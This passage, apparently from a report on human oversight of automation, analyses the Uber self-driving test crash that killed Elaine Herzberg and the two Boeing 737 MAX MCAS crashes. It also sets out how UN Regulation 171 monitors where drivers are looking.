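| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object, standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
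| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |

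The software had been tracking Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it recognised the emergency, and then it did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay whenever a hazard required severe braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but she got no signal that the delay had begun. If the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the software did not apply it to reduce the impact. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet (under 4 metres) from Herzberg.

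The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking system. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course and also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

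Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with Volvo's system switched on. By then, Uber had changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands take priority. The two systems did conflict, but the companies solved the problem within nine months of the crash.

### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car recorded the operator's face. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that the phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

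If the operator had been paying attention, she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Street lights lit the road well enough, and nothing blocked the view.

The NTSB therefore determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against complacency also contributed, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

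The NTSB treats watching television at the wheel as both a deliberate distraction and complacency, a typical effect of supervising automation that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. An operator who has looked away on dozens of trips without consequences has little reason to expect any on the next one.

Uber also had evidence that the problem went beyond one employee. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber found these violations even though managers seldom checked the videos and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

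### From two operators to one

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. This let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

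The tablet simplified note-taking, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB adds that a second person can spot a hazard and reminds the first of what the job requires. If a second operator had looked away just as often, at unrelated moments, nobody would have been watching the road about 12 percent of the time (0.34 × 0.34) instead of 34 percent. Taking notes would also have used some of the second operator's attention, but few people would stream a television show next to a colleague who might report them.

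### What more training could have changed

| Failing | Who could correct it | Would more operator training have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Software discarded an object's earlier positions | Uber's engineers | No |
| Software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Uber's engineers | Operators already practised for this, but had to be watching |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off and Uber's held back | Uber's engineers, with Volvo | No |
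| The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | Uber's engineers | No, because nobody can react that fast |
| One person did the work of two | Uber's managers | No |
| Managers rarely checked the videos | Uber's managers | No, though training for managers might have |
| The operator watched her phone | The operator and her managers | Perhaps a little |

Training was most likely to help in the case in the last row. Uber had explained its phone policy in the first week of training, but the policy was part of a longer booklet, and operators did not sign it separately. A session on distraction might have persuaded some of them to put their phones away, but the job of watching a mostly reliable car would have been just as dull.

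After the crash, Uber expanded its operator training, including on distracted driving, and had each operator acknowledge the phone policy. It brought back the second operator, limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift, and cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. It also added a camera system that sounds a chime if the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Because Uber made these changes together, nobody can tell how much the extra training contributed.

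The engineers also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. If the simulation is right, Herzberg would have survived even though the operator was looking at her phone.

### The expertise Boeing assumed

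The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies on expertise that users actually have. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not AI. The case is still relevant because Boeing counted on the pilots' skill when it assessed how dangerous a software failure would be.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

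The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from one of the two sensors that measured the angle was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

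If the sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on preliminary findings from both crash investigations, Boeing expected pilots to readily notice the unwanted movement, immediately counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser". The last step of that procedure was to flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor, and adjust the stabiliser by hand. Pilots had only seconds for the first response, because a single MCAS movement lasted about ten seconds.

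Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

The assumptions also affected how strict the design requirements were. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That classification assumed that pilots would respond in time, and it determined which safety requirements the equipment had to meet. By assuming competent users, Boeing therefore left part of the problem to the last step of the risk control hierarchy and also lowered the standard for the first step.

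### Why pilots were not told about MCAS

Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' training because it assumed that they would recognise a malfunction as the familiar runaway stabiliser, according to the magazine Flying. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without time in a simulator, and presenting MCAS as an important new function could have put that commercial goal at risk.

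The first reason has some merit, because a pilot in trouble needs to know the symptom and the remedy, and a manual that explained every possible cause would be hard to use. But leaving out causes works only if pilots can recognise the symptom. Boeing expected them to identify a runaway from *continuous* movement of the stabiliser. MCAS stopped when the pilot used the switches on the control wheel, which could look like a successful correction, and then started again.

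### A simulator test without the alarms

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that could set MCAS off, because it wanted to study the response regardless of the cause. But on the accident flights, the faulty sensor reading that set off MCAS also triggered other warnings.

| What the crew had to deal with | Boeing's simulator tests | The two accident flights |
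|---|---|---|
| Nose moving down, control column harder to hold | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Master Caution, a general alert | No | Yes, on the Ethiopian Airlines flight |

Pilots in the simulator had one problem to deal with, but the crews on the accident flights faced several warnings at once, each calling for a different checklist, and first had to work out which problem mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how these simultaneous warnings could affect pilots' responses.

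The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight is the best argument for relying on pilots. It had the same sensor fault but a different crew. After several unwanted movements, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He returned the switches to normal, saw the problem come back almost at once, and turned the motor off again. The crew worked through three checklists and finished the flight.

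So a qualified crew could do what Boeing expected, but not as quickly as Boeing had assumed, and other crews did not manage it. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. Three flights are too few to calculate how often crews would succeed, but they show that the assumption needed testing with all the alarms on.

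A joint study by the FAA and the industry had pointed to this weakness in 2002, when it called for better ways to determine how people respond to failures. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, they consider every alert that could accompany the failure. It also recommended that the FAA develop methods to check such assumptions, and it asked for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

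### Information first, then a new design

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the flight manual. The change added a description of what a faulty sensor could do and an instruction for pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. MCAS itself stayed the same, so the only immediate remedy for a design fault was information for safety, in the terms of the risk control hierarchy.

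Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots faced the same kind of failure. They discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, appear to have used them. But by then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric motor responded to two brief commands from the pilots, so it had evidently been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

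The information did not prevent the second crash, even though the crew seem to have known the remedy. It would be unfair to judge the pilots from this sequence of events alone, and the NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the crews' actions. The sequence also does not prove that training was useless, because a paragraph in a manual is much less training than an hour in a simulator with all the alarms sounding.

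After that crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft with an emergency order and identified parts of the design for Boeing to address (FAA, *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary*, 2021). Boeing changed MCAS so it compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It also stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly on the same high reading, and limited its force so pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots had to complete simulator training before they flew the MAX again.

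The new design prevents one faulty sensor from starting the sequence, whoever is flying. The training covers what can still go wrong, such as a runaway stabiliser with another cause. With the old software, even well-trained pilots would have had to respond correctly within seconds every time a sensor failed at the wrong moment.

### Two tests that left out the difficult part

Uber and Boeing had both checked that people could respond to the hazard. Uber's trainees reacted to dummies on a course where they had been told to expect them. This did not show whether they would still be watching the road after 40 uneventful minutes, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring. Boeing's pilots handled a moving stabiliser, but without the alarms that would accompany it in flight.

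Both companies could have run more realistic tests without spending much. Uber already had hours of video of its operators at work and only had to watch a random sample. Boeing could have fed a false sensor reading into a simulator and let it trigger the other warnings.

The two accidents also called for different remedies. A camera that monitors where people look would not have helped the pilots, who were fully occupied with the emergency. The Uber operator would have been helped little by clearer alarms, because the car's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact.

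### Rules that check where drivers look

Many cars on sale can steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Ordinary drivers then have much the same task as Uber's operator, without the three weeks of training. The NTSB had already cited inattention and overreliance on such systems in crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets conditions for approving driver-assistance systems in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. It was issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which administers international vehicle rules. The regulation would not have applied to Uber's car, because that car was meant eventually to drive itself.

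Manufacturers must explain the system's limits to drivers in plain language and free of charge, and may not describe it misleadingly. But UNECE accepts that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand this information. It also expects that drivers will supervise less closely as systems improve. The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Uber required its operators to hover their hands over the wheel, which would not count as hands-on under the regulation.

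If a driver looks away from the road at more than 10 kilometres per hour, the car has to respond within these limits:

| Seconds since the driver looked away | Latest permitted response |
|---|---|
| 5 | A request to look at the road |
| 8 | A stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | An instruction to take control immediately |
| 18 | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

On an earlier lap in Tempe, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. A car that followed these limits would have started to stop more than 8 seconds before she looked up. If a driver's inattention leads to more than one such stop, the manufacturer must prevent the driver from switching the system on again during that trip.

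Her last glance down before the crash lasted about 5 seconds, so a car that waited the full time allowed might have warned her only as she was already looking up, one second before impact. In the final three minutes, she looked down 23 times, mostly for less than 3 seconds. The regulation also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances, but leaves the method to them.

The regulation also forbids the assistance system to switch off or suppress the car's emergency braking, which would have been a more useful rule at that moment because Uber had done this to Volvo's system. The regulation combines a check on the driver with a measure that works if the check fails.

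The time limits come from the original text, and the rules are still changing. The United Nations (2025) has given notice of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a further draft from March 2026 that would revise how cars detect disengaged drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets separate approval rules for systems that warn drowsy or inattentive drivers.

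Cameras can check only part of what supervision requires. UNECE acknowledges that current systems detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly measure whether a driver is thinking about the road. A driver who looks straight ahead with both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else would pass these checks.
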